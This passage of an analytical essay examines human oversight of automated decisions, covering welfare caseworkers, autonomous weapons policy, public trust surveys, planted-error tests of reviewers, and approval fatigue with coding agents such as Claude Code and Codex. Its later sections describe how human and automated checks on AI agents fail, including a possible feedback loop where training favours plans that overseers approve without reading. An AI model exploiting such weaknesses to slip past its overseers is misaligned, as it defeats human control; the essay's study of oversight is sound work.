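More questions make a decision easier to explain, because each one reveals something about what the software was doing at that point. They also make it harder to say who caused the outcome, since the caseworker's answers and the software's calculations affect each other. If the caseworker only approves the result at the end, her contribution is clear, but how the software reached the result is not. Chiodo and colleagues conclude that this trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it is unavoidable.

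Calling the trade-off "unavoidable" may be too strong. The three arrangements have formal definitions, but the case for the trade-off is a prose argument, not a mathematical proof. If the office kept the inputs and the software version, it could rerun a case with one answer changed and see whether the result changed. This would recover some of the missing information, although a different early answer might also have led to different questions later.

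The office can also assign responsibility in advance. The caseworker might be responsible for answering each question carefully, and the manager for how the software uses the answers. This makes it harder to leave all the blame with the caseworker, though it does not show which answer caused a particular mistake.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

A claimant wins a dispute with a former employer and receives eleven months of unpaid wages in March. Her income for that month is far above the limit, so the software rejects her claim, although she will have nothing to live on in April. Aristotle discussed this kind of problem in the *Nicomachean Ethics*: a law has to be general, and sometimes a case comes up for which the general rule is wrong. The argument for discretion applies this to machines:

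1. Every rule is general, including one that software has learned from past cases.
2. Some cases have features that matter to the right decision but that nobody foresaw.
3. Recognising such a case takes judgement, which people have and software lacks.
4. A person should therefore be able to depart from the software's output.

A person who can make exceptions may make them out of prejudice. In the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment, people overrode a fair AI system partly to suit their own preferences. A caseworker may find it easier to make an exception for a claimant who writes well or who resembles her. The office can require written reasons for each exception and have an auditor compare exceptions across groups of claimants. This makes patterns of prejudice easier to find, though it will not remove the prejudice.

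The claim that software lacks judgement is also weaker than it was. A language model with access to the claimant's letter may well notice the back pay. If software recognised unusual cases better than caseworkers did, this argument would favour the software. But a low error rate in tests is weak evidence that it does, because test cases tend to come from the past and the difficult cases are unlike those.

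Discretion also affects how the office measures mistakes. If the office counts the rule's answer as correct, it will record a caseworker's good judgement in granting the back-pay claim as a false override. Some of the 40 mistakes per 1,000 claims could be of this kind. Before the office concludes that the software is more accurate, someone should read a sample of the cases where caseworkers departed from the rule.

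Leaving a decision with a person adds no discretion if the law allows no exceptions. For example, if benefit law counts income in the month it arrives, the caseworker can only apply the rule or ask the people who wrote it to change it.

### Autonomous weapons

Weapons are the hardest case, because nobody can undo a killing and the person killed gets no hearing. The US military defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. By this definition, some have been in service for decades. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) gives the example of the Phalanx, a gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. Its operator can switch on an automatic mode when there are too many incoming missiles for a person to track. Swissinfo reports that in summer 2026 the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross could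 not confirm that anyone had used autonomous weapons that would have to tell a combatant from a wounded soldier. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) refers to growing reports of autonomous weapons on the battlefield.

US policy does not prohibit these weapons. The Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last updated in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that human judgement means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which does not require manual control.

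The directive does not contain the words "human in the loop", and Horowitz, whose office at the Pentagon rewrote it, says this was intentional. He describes a future missile that looks for its own target after launch and cannot be overruled. He argues that the commander who authorised the use of force and the operator who fired the missile have both exercised human judgement. Similarly, he says the commander who authorised the mission would be responsible for future uncrewed aircraft that attack enemy bombers on their own.

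The directive effectively requires a controller who sets limits in advance. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for more input. These limits address the argument from responsibility if the commander knows where the targeting software fails. They address the argument from discretion much less well, because nobody can call the missile back if the target turns out to be an airliner. Horowitz notes, though, that existing guided missiles also find their targets after launch.

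Similarly, the US government opposes the phrase "meaningful human control" because it thinks the phrase implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons have. This objection is fair for some uses of the phrase, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions do not require constant supervision. The American wording is also weak in one respect, since the updated directive repeated the old provision on "appropriate" judgement without clarifying it, as Human Rights Watch (2023) complained. The government has been stricter about nuclear weapons. Its 2022 policy promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decisions on their use.

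Other participants in the UN talks want firmer rules. The ICRC (2022) objected that autonomous weapons in effect replace human decisions about life and death with sensors and software. In March 2026, it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and on those that target people directly (ICRC, 2026). It would allow other autonomous weapons if their targets, duration, area and situations of use were limited, and if people supervised them and could deactivate them.

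The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people fits the argument from respect, since shooting down an incoming rocket involves no judgement about a person. But respect cannot require a hearing in war, because human soldiers do not give their enemies one either. At most, it requires that a person has considered whether the particular individual is a lawful target. A crew bombing a distant building may not meet that standard, so anyone who makes this argument must either object to some ordinary weapons too or explain why software should be treated differently.

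In August 2026 the ICRC supported the draft text in the talks as a basis for negotiation but called for the ban to be added. The expert talks ended on 5 September with a report that Human Rights Watch considered significantly weakened, although a record number of states by then supported negotiating binding rules.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose review conference ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries involved will continue their discussions until 2028. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes the lack of a mandate to both Russia and the United States. Countries have therefore not yet settled whether any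 future rules will be binding.

### If the machine kills fewer civilians

Using an accurate autonomous weapon might be morally required. The laws of war oblige an attacker to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. If an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as a human gunner in the same attack, choosing the gunner would mean accepting the extra deaths to keep a person in the decision. The US government made part of this case in a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, writing that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians.

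If the premise is true, the argument is strong, since neither respect nor responsibility easily outweighs a child's life. But the premise is hard to establish, because an enemy will try to deceive the software in ways the tests didn't cover. A safer weapon can also do more harm in total. If it halved civilian deaths per strike but its low cost led to three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

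Software that is better than a person at hitting a chosen target may not be better at choosing the target. An army could therefore be obliged to let the machine aim and still have good reason to let a person decide whom to attack. To justify removing the person altogether, the army would need evidence that the machine is also better at making that decision.

*Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV called for "effective, informed, and responsible" human oversight of any decision about someone's life or freedom, or about whether to use force. He made no exception for accurate machines. He also urged governments to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. His call for oversight is less strict than requiring a person to make each decision, because a controller can oversee decisions without making them.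 But "informed" would exclude a commander who did not know how the weapon selects its targets, and including decisions about freedom extends the principle to prisons and courts.

### A test for each argument

An organisation that keeps a decision with a person for ethical reasons can check whether the arrangement serves those reasons. Approval given without reading the case fails every test below. It undermines responsibility most, because the signature makes it look as if somebody understood and accepted the decision.

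| Argument | Test | Role that can pass | What a token approval does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | Can the affected person still change the outcome by giving reasons to someone who understands them? | Validator who hears the person; auditor who hears appeals, if the harm can wait | Nobody has listened |
| Responsibility | Can the organisation name a person who knew how the system might fail and could have prevented this outcome? | Controller or validator with enough knowledge and power; auditor for harm that a correction could have prevented | Puts the blame on someone who had no real control |
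| Discretion | May the person depart from the output for a good reason, and do they know enough about the case to see one? | Validator; auditor, if the decision is reversible | Exceptional cases go through like any other |

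## What human involvement does for public trust

A claimant who receives a rejection letter cannot tell whether the caseworker read her file before approving the rejection. The letter has only a signature and perhaps a statement that a person reviewed the decision. She may accept the decision because of that statement, even if the review was a formality.

Trust is people's willingness to accept and rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. Either can exist without the other, so a deployer has to assess both. If claimants distrust accurate software, some may not apply for money they are owed, and others will dispute correct decisions. If they trust faulty software, they will leave its mistakes unchallenged. Neither an error count nor a satisfaction survey is enough to detect both problems.

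Adding a person to an AI system can raise trust without making the system more trustworthy. Laux said on the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast in February 2026 that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear a human is in the loop, but that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective.

### Which decisions people want a person to make

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, compared Swiss opinion before and after the launch of ChatGPT. They surveyed 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in mid-2023, and weighted both samples to represent the population. Respondents considered seven decisions: detecting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing applicants for interview, ending a therapy and releasing a prisoner. Averaged over all seven, their preferences were:

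| Best way to decide | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides; a person always checks and intervenes if necessary | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A person decides, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A person alone, without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |

The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" also rose, from 24% to 30%. Answers varied widely depending on the decision. Only about 3% accepted AI without human oversight for ending a therapy, and by 2023 about 40% wanted no AI at all in the highest-stakes scenarios.

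Views changed enough in the 17 months between the two surveys that an organisation can't rely on an old survey, though the surveys cannot show that generative AI caused the change. People with university degrees hardly changed their views, while those with less education became more critical. If a welfare office's claimants have less formal education than the population as a whole, they may be more sceptical than the national figures suggest.

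American surveys from 2026 show a similar reluctance. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* covers 5,154 adults questioned online in July about AI's role in decisions on parole, loans, hiring, college places and which patients get a medical procedure first. For each decision, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final choice unsupervised, and 45% to 54% wanted no AI at all. Most respondents (72%) had used a major AI tool, but even among daily users, 48% described themselves as worried about AI.

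The percentages depend on how the question is asked. In a YouGov survey of 1,126 Americans in June 2026, 25% would definitely or probably let AI decide on their mortgage or loan without human oversight, well above the Rutgers figure. The Rutgers survey also offered AI as an assistant, an option that may have drawn some people away from full automation. Such surveys are more useful for ranking decisions by how willing people are to leave them to AI than for setting a threshold of acceptance.

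Many people want a human involved even if AI is more accurate. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans how they would want their medical scans read if AI had proved more accurate than a human, 81% chose AI and a human together, 14% chose a human alone and 3% chose AI alone. However, in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, adding people to an AI system that outperformed them made the results worse on average. Those who chose both may assume that a second opinion can only help.

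### More use, less accuracy

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, measured both effects in one experiment. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test. For each block of five pupils, participants chose to get estimates from either a statistical model or another person. They knew both sources were equally accurate on average.

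Participants who could not adjust the model's estimates chose to use the model 66% of the time. The option to adjust them raised this by seven percentage points. This option also made people more confident in their predictions (48 out of 100, compared with 41) and slightly less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentile ranks instead of 17.4.

Participants adjusted the estimates least where adjustment was most needed. They changed 60% of the estimates with the largest errors, compared with 64% of the others, and when they did change a very wrong estimate, they changed it by less than they changed the others.

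Greater use could still make up for the lost accuracy if people would otherwise rely on something worse. On these figures, if everyone who turned down the model had relied on their own guess instead, letting people adjust the model's estimates would reduce the overall error only if those guesses were off by more than about 24 percentile ranks. A hospital whose doctors ignore a good diagnostic tool might likewise reduce errors by letting them adjust its results.

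The loss was small, and unlike many caseworkers, the participants were not experts and had no more information than the model. The experiment also measured trust among people who use a system, which may differ from trust among the people it is used to assess. A caseworker's ability to adjust the output gives a claimant no control over it.

### The charge of false reassurance

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that an ineffective human check does harm because it reassures people. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some rely on officials' discretion to override the software, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. He found that they rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms, while most of the evidence suggests that people do it badly. The promise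 of a human check then makes it easier for an agency to adopt software it could not otherwise justify.

One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider the score if they also used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence is useless if it can improve sentencing only by changing some.

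Agencies can also use the human check to deflect criticism of software they promote as objective. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of its software for deciding what help jobseekers receive. When the public objected, the service described the same software as only a second opinion for staff to review. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the staff, who become what is called a "moral crumple zone".

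Green's claim about the evidence is too broad in light of later research, since people who are better at a task than the AI tend to improve its results. He also uses "human oversight" to mean only human judgement at the moment of a particular decision. This is mostly a validator's work, so his critique doesn't show that auditors and controllers fail.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) model the term on "greenwashing" and define it as the use of phrases such as "human in the loop" to present a system in the best light without disclosing its possible downsides. They partly blame the loop metaphor. In a control loop, a person's instructions go back to the machine and change what it does. But someone whom a friend keeps "in the loop" only receives information, and nobody expects them to act. A company can use the phrase to mean only that a person is kept informed, and let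 customers assume that the person can change what the system does.

One paper on humanwashing suggests asking what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence supports that. If no effect is evident, it considers humanwashing likely. These are good questions to put to a vendor, but a missing study doesn't prove that a reviewer is useless. The paper is an argument about language and does not measure how common humanwashing is.

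A high agreement rate between staff and software can come from either careful review or a nominal check. Staff in Catalonia agree 96.8% of the time with RisCanvi, software that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Their check looks nominal, especially as only 18% of the software's positive predictions are correct. But an 18% risk may still be well above the average prisoner's, and if the software rates most prisoners as low-risk, a careful reviewer would often agree. Determining whether the check is nominal would require measuring how often staff catch the software's errors.

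### Evidence first, then approval

Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. He argues that before an agency uses an algorithm in a high-stakes decision, it should publish a written case for doing so, and the public or an elected body should approve it. He does not propose letting algorithms run without people.

The agency first has to show that using the algorithm is acceptable, since better oversight cannot justify a use that violates people's rights. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how reliable the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the agency can rely on it for most or all of the decision, and too much human involvement may make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people should also decide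 without it unless experiments show that it improves their decisions.

Those experiments would start with laypeople, who are cheap to recruit, and continue with the officials who will do the job. The agency would also need a plan to monitor how officials use the algorithm after introducing it. For the approval stage, Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's consent for surveillance technology since 2018.

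A skilled reviewer cannot replace public approval when values conflict. Rahwan (2017) argues in *Society-in-the-Loop* that one overseer can serve goals everybody shares, such as landing a plane safely, but that society has to settle conflicts between values and decide who bears the burdens. For example, a caseworker can find wrong rejections, but she has no authority to decide how many wrong grants the public should accept to prevent one of them.

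Laux supports testing overseers but warns that testing works better for some goals than for others. People agree that fewer deaths are better but disagree about what counts as a fair decision, and a report full of figures can hide that disagreement.

### Whether some check is better than none

One reply to Green is that even a tired caseworker will catch an occasional absurd rejection that nobody would catch without her. Michigan's fraud accusations, for example, were wrong less often when a person had reviewed them.

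The reply holds only if people behave the same way with and without the check. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 20 claimants. If the office tells them that a computer decided alone, eight appeal and win, so 12 remain wrongly rejected. Now suppose a hurried caseworker first catches two of the 20 mistakes. The office tells the other 18 claimants that a caseworker reviewed the decision, so only a quarter of them appeal, and four or five win. That leaves 13 or 14 people wrongly rejected, more than with no caseworker. She would have to catch more than four mistakes for claimants to be better off.

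The drop in appeals is an assumption, which an office could test by comparing appeal rates before and after it changes its letter. If the rate doesn't fall, a weak check that changes few correct decisions to wrong ones is probably still worth keeping while the office improves it. But the office should not advertise the check as a safeguard until it has evidence that the check works.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), as summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report* for October 2020, warns against both full automation and the "token human". It calls for people who have real autonomy and the training to work without the system. An Air France crash illustrates the danger, because the autopilot handed control back to pilots who had not trained to fly without it. This argument supports involving a capable person, but gives little support to keeping one who only signs off on decisions.

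### Overseers who are themselves checked

Laux starts from the assumption that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. He draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who observed that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Voters can rely on a government partly because courts and elections limit the damage if it turns out to be bad. Laux calls the equivalent for AI "institutionalised distrust" and derives six principles from it:

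| Principle | What the welfare office might do |
|---|---|
| Justification | Give reasons for relying on caseworkers, and test whether they catch errors |
| Periodical mandates | Change its outside auditors regularly, so that they have less reason to please it |
| Collective decisions | Have several people decide the most serious cases |
| Limited powers | Let a separate body with similar expertise check the auditors |
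| Accountability | Let claimants challenge failures of oversight |
| Transparency | Publish how oversight works and how overseers did in tests |

The principles can conflict. For example, an auditor who leaves after two years takes away the experience that made the audits good. Groups can also amplify their members' errors instead of cancelling them out. The AI Act's two-person check on biometric identification may guard against one dishonest employee, but Laux thinks two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy by pooling their judgements.

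Those who check the overseers may need checking too, and this has no natural end. Laux suggests that competition between providers of oversight could help, as each would try to show that it is more competent. But if the organisation under review chooses and pays the provider, providers may compete to be lenient, a danger Laux recognises. Competition is safer if a regulator or the court chooses the provider.

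None of this guarantees that people will trust the system. Laux argues that nobody can create trust on command, so the best an organisation can do is be trustworthy and show that it is.

### What each role can show the public

Gallup (2026) found that most Americans have little or no trust in businesses' use of AI, so simply saying that "a human is involved" may do little to reassure them. About three-quarters of respondents to the Rutgers survey wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers. A useful disclosure would also explain what the people involved do.

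When a decision has a human validator, the office can tell the public who made it, or at least name the post if staff need protection from threats. This does more for public trust if the office also publishes how often its caseworkers depart from the software's proposals and how often a second check finds they were right to do so.

An auditor can report the sample size and separate error rates for wrong grants and wrong rejections. Claimants also need to know how often caseworkers err when deciding alone, because a 2% error rate sounds bad to someone who doesn't know that people get 4% wrong. Claimants may still trust the office less after seeing these figures than they would after a vague promise of human review, which is a reason to improve the service rather than keep the promise vague.

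The auditor who hears appeals can show that they work by reporting how many rejected claimants appeal, how long they wait and how many succeed. A low success rate could mean that the first decisions were good or that the appeals are a formality, so somebody independent should recheck a sample of the failed appeals.

The office can show the public that a controller has the power to stop the software by publishing who the controller is, what would make them stop it and when they last did. If nobody has stopped the software in three years, the public cannot tell whether it ran without problems or nobody was watching it. A dated record of a drill would at least show that the off switch works and that staff can take over the claims.

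## Setting up review before a decision takes effect

A validator can judge a case only if they have time to read it, so an organisation should work out its reviewers' capacity before it designs anything else. Suppose a national benefits agency wants a person to approve every rejection that its software proposes. The software proposes 1,000 a day, and a proper review takes six minutes, so the reviews take 100 hours a day. If each reviewer can spend seven hours a day on cases, the agency needs 15 reviewers.

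Ten reviewers have only 70 hours in total, which leaves 4.2 minutes per case, or 3.4 minutes when two of them are ill. Reviewers are unlikely to make up the time by speeding up every step equally. If comparing the payroll record with the claim takes two minutes, it is the easiest step to skip, and reviewers who skip it won't notice when the income belongs to a stranger.

The agency can hire five more reviewers. If the law allows, it can instead send reviewers only the cases most likely to be wrong and automate the rest. It can also let cases wait. Ten reviewers who take six minutes per case finish 700 of the 1,000 cases that arrive each day, so the queue grows by 300 a day. After 20 working days it holds 6,000 cases, nearly nine days' work. The agency should set the six-minute figure by timing people who do the review well, not by dividing the available hours by the number of cases.

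In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the kinds of answer that the AI marked too generously, or concentrating on borderline marks. The workshops were about how people experience the job, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors. Studies cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that time pressure and complex tasks may also make reviewers rely too much on a system's advice.

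### Designing the approval step

A reviewer who sees the software's answer first tends to stay close to it when judging the case, an effect called anchoring. For work that isn't urgent, the EDPS mentions the option of having reviewers record their own decision before they see the system's. Similarly, when two people must approve something, the second reviewer is less likely to copy the first one's verdict if they can't see it.

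Reviewers take longer when they judge a case before seeing the software's answer, because they have to work through the whole case. If that takes ten minutes instead of six, the agency's 1,000 daily cases need 167 hours of review. Doing it for a random tenth of cases reduces the total to 107 hours and lets the agency compare the two groups. Suppose reviewers agree with the software in 90% of the cases they judge blind and in 99% of the rest. The nine-point gap is an estimate of how much seeing the answer changes their decisions. Some of those changes will be improvements, so the agency would still have to recheck a sample to find out how many.

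Reviewers also need the evidence behind an answer, and an explanation of the answer is a poor substitute. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Wrong recommendations with simple, easily understood explanations made their choices significantly less accurate. Other research the EDPS cites suggests that well-designed explanations can reduce automation bias. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite findings that people treat fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer is accurate.

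The welfare office should put the payroll record next to the claim on the caseworker's screen and line up the names, dates of birth and employers so that a mismatch is easy to see.

A reviewer who spots an error must also be free to act on it. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment services used software that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined the help they received. Advisers were allowed to change a category, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work and too little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes for fear of scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated debt notices, many employees passed notices on without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

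Formal permission to disagree is therefore not enough, and may not be even without pressure from managers. Green cites research in which police officers followed an algorithm's wrong advice although nothing obliged them to. An office can at least avoid making it harder to disagree than to approve. If changing a proposal requires a written reason and approving it takes one click, a tired caseworker will approve. Asking for a short reason either way removes this difference. Managers should judge a change by whether it was reasonable on the evidence, since a caseworker who gets into trouble for one mistaken change will probably make fewer good ones.

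Training works best when it includes the system's own mistakes. People who see a system fail while they are learning to use it may be less prone to automation bias afterwards, according to research cited by the EDPS. The welfare office could collect past claims in which the software used the wrong income and mix them with claims it got right. If caseworkers see only errors, they may just learn to object more often. After each claim, the trainer should show them the correct answer. Participants in Faas and colleagues' study also wanted to exchange views with other reviewers, which an office can arrange by having caseworkers discuss the claims they disagreed on.

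### Planting cases with known errors

Airports test their baggage screeners while they work. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of fictional weapons into the X-ray images at unpredictable intervals, then immediately tells the screener whether they caught or missed the item. An office can measure its validators' catch rate in much the same way:

1. Take closed cases in which the software made an error that staff later found, and change the names and dates.
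2. Add some proposals that a second person has confirmed as correct, to measure how often reviewers wrongly change them.
3. Put both kinds into the ordinary queue at random, looking exactly like real work.
4. Stop each planted case after the reviewer's decision, so that no letter or payment goes out.
5. Tell the reviewer afterwards which case it was and what the right answer was.

Planted errors should be rare. If the agency's software gets 2% of its 1,000 daily proposals wrong, there are 20 real errors a day. Adding ten planted errors would raise the share of errors to about 3%, which is unlikely to make reviewers much more alert, but adding a hundred might. Reviewing the ten extra cases takes an hour a day.

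After ten working days, the agency has 100 results. If reviewers caught 60, the team's catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. But each of the ten reviewers has seen only about ten planted errors, so someone who caught five could have a true rate anywhere from roughly 20% to 80%. The agency can use these early figures to detect a weak review step, but not to identify a weak reviewer.

There is another reason not to rank staff by them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers may reuse the data to assess performance. Reviewers whose pay depends on planted cases will also put their effort into recognising them. It is safer to tell staff that tests happen, and to respond to misses with a break, a lighter queue or more training.

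Many organisations look at the override rate instead, because the software already records it. But a low override rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers catch errors. Two reviewers could each receive 1,000 proposals, 20 of them wrong, and each change 20. Both would have an override rate of 2%, even if one changed 18 of the wrong proposals and two correct ones, while the other changed 20 correct ones and missed every error. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed it in 95% of cases. Like the agreement rate in Catalonia's prisons, that figure doesn't show whether the reviewers caught the system's errors.

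Reviewers may have stopped reading if the logs show that reviews are getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that hard cases take no longer than easy ones. The office can also count how often reviewers open the payroll record. These signs are easy to collect and help the office decide where to plant more tests, but they don't measure the catch rate.

### Durham's risk tool

Commentators often cite the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), used by police in Durham, England, as a case of officers gradually coming to defer to an algorithm. The tool forecast whether a person in custody had a high, moderate or low risk of reoffending. People forecast to be at moderate risk could join a rehabilitation programme and avoid prosecution. The EDPS writes that officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool.

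The published figures do not show how far this is true. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) reports that the first version of HART required officers to record their own forecast each time. In the early results, officers and HART agreed only 55.5% of the time. This suggests that officers were not simply deferring to the tool, but it doesn't show that they were judging carefully. They disliked extremes and forecast a moderate risk in 61.4% of cases. They may also have recorded one forecast and then acted on the tool's.

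Outsiders would need figures on decisions over several years to tell whether officers became more deferential. The BBC's *Police warned about using algorithms to decide who's locked up* reports that the force refused to tell the campaign group Liberty how often officers used their discretion. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled* reports, from a freedom of information request, that HART made 22,265 assessments of 12,200 people between 2016 and 2021.

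Accuracy would not have revealed it either. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports that HART is right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. An officer who simply copied HART would have gained fewer than two correct forecasts in a hundred, too small a change for a supervisor to notice. When a person and a system are about equally accurate, only a record of the person's independent judgements can show that the person has stopped making them. An office that asks for such a record in a pilot should therefore keep asking for it afterwards, at least in a sample of cases.

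The force said it stopped using HART in September 2020 because of the resources needed to keep the model up to date and to meet ethical and legal requirements. An organisation that plans for its reviewers' hours should budget for this work too.

### Approval requests from coding agents

Better evidence of decay comes from AI agents that write and run software. An agent may ask its user's permission before each command, so a user can face dozens of requests in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of these requests.

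Most of those commands were probably safe, so Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. It had 1,053 paid professional testers work on a coding task, and one request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

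Anthropic had a reason to publish a low figure, because it was replacing these requests with an automated check. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. The fall during a session is harder to dismiss, because the automated check caught about the same share of commands late in a session as early on, which suggests the later commands were no harder to recognise.

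People also change how they supervise over months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced Claude Code users. The table puts its figures next to the experiment's:

| Measure | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20%, for users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
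| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9%, for more experienced users |
| Planted dangerous commands that testers refused | About 17%, early in a session | About 5%, after 50 or more requests |

Anthropic interprets the first two rows as a change of method: experienced users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong, which makes them controllers rather than validators. This is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean that the user caught a danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

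People pay more attention when there is more to decide. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Many probably did so because they wanted a different approach rather than because they had spotted a risk, but they must at least have read the plan. An organisation can therefore ask people to approve complete pieces of work or irreversible actions, and let the agent take smaller steps alone within set limits.

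Developers have handed most of the small approvals to a second AI system. Anthropic began making its automated check the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative set of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In that set, 720 actions would have interrupted the user, and the automated reviewer approved 713 of them.

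Only three of the 10,000 actions then reached a person. Somebody who gets three requests can read them properly, but sees only what the automated reviewer refused, so will miss anything it wrongly let through. Planted cases are useful here too, for both the person and the automated reviewer.

### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues regard such decay as built into the job. Their argument has four steps:

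1. Reliable oversight takes attention, knowledge of the work and an understanding of what the system is doing at the moment.
2. Agents produce plans, actions and explanations faster than people can review them, so people fall back on quick signs such as whether a summary sounds right.
3. Because the agent does the work, people get less practice in the skills they need to judge it.
4. The longer people oversee an agent, the less able they become to do it: "Oversight degrades the overseer."

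The paper also warns of a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on users' reactions. If tired users approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, training may produce more plans like these, which are even easier to approve without reading. The paper does not measure this loop in a working system.

The evidence for the argument is uneven. Anthropic's experiment directly supports the claim that attention falls within a session. The claim of lasting damage to judgement relies partly on users' own accounts and on early findings about brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Writing an essay is quite different from supervising an agent. The drop in detection among Polish endoscopists is more relevant, although those doctors were using AI as an aid.

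One objection is that people will adapt, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. The interruption figures give the objection some support, since experienced users do seem to find another way of supervising, but the figures don't show that the new way catches more errors. Another objection is that clearer explanations and better logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that a better screen does not help someone who has been approving requests all afternoon.

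It recommends enforced breaks, and rotation between tasks or between doing the same task with and without AI. It also recommends that no one who benefits from an approval should be the one to give it. These measures don't depend on reviewers noticing their own fatigue. The paper does not test them, and the evidence for rotation is indirect. A welfare office can cheaply check whether rotation might help by comparing how many planted errors caseworkers catch in their first and last hours. If they catch fewer in the last hours, they could switch to deciding some claims without the software, which would also keep them in practice.

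### Work that no available reviewer can judge

Sometimes the person who must approve an output cannot judge it, even when fully alert. The number of individual Codex users who are not developers rose 137-fold after August 2025, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. Many of them presumably approve code they cannot read.

The work can then be split so that a machine checks whether the output meets a specification and people check whether the specification describes the right thing. Mathematicians can do this with recent AI proofs that come in a formal version. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and results already proved, so nobody has to read a long proof to know that the formal statement is true.

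Someone who knows the subject still has to read the statement and its definitions, because a correct proof of the wrong statement also passes. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may not mean what it meant there. Assumptions can also contradict each other. For example, any claim about even prime numbers greater than two is provable, because there are none. Reading the statement and definitions is usually far less work than reading the proof.

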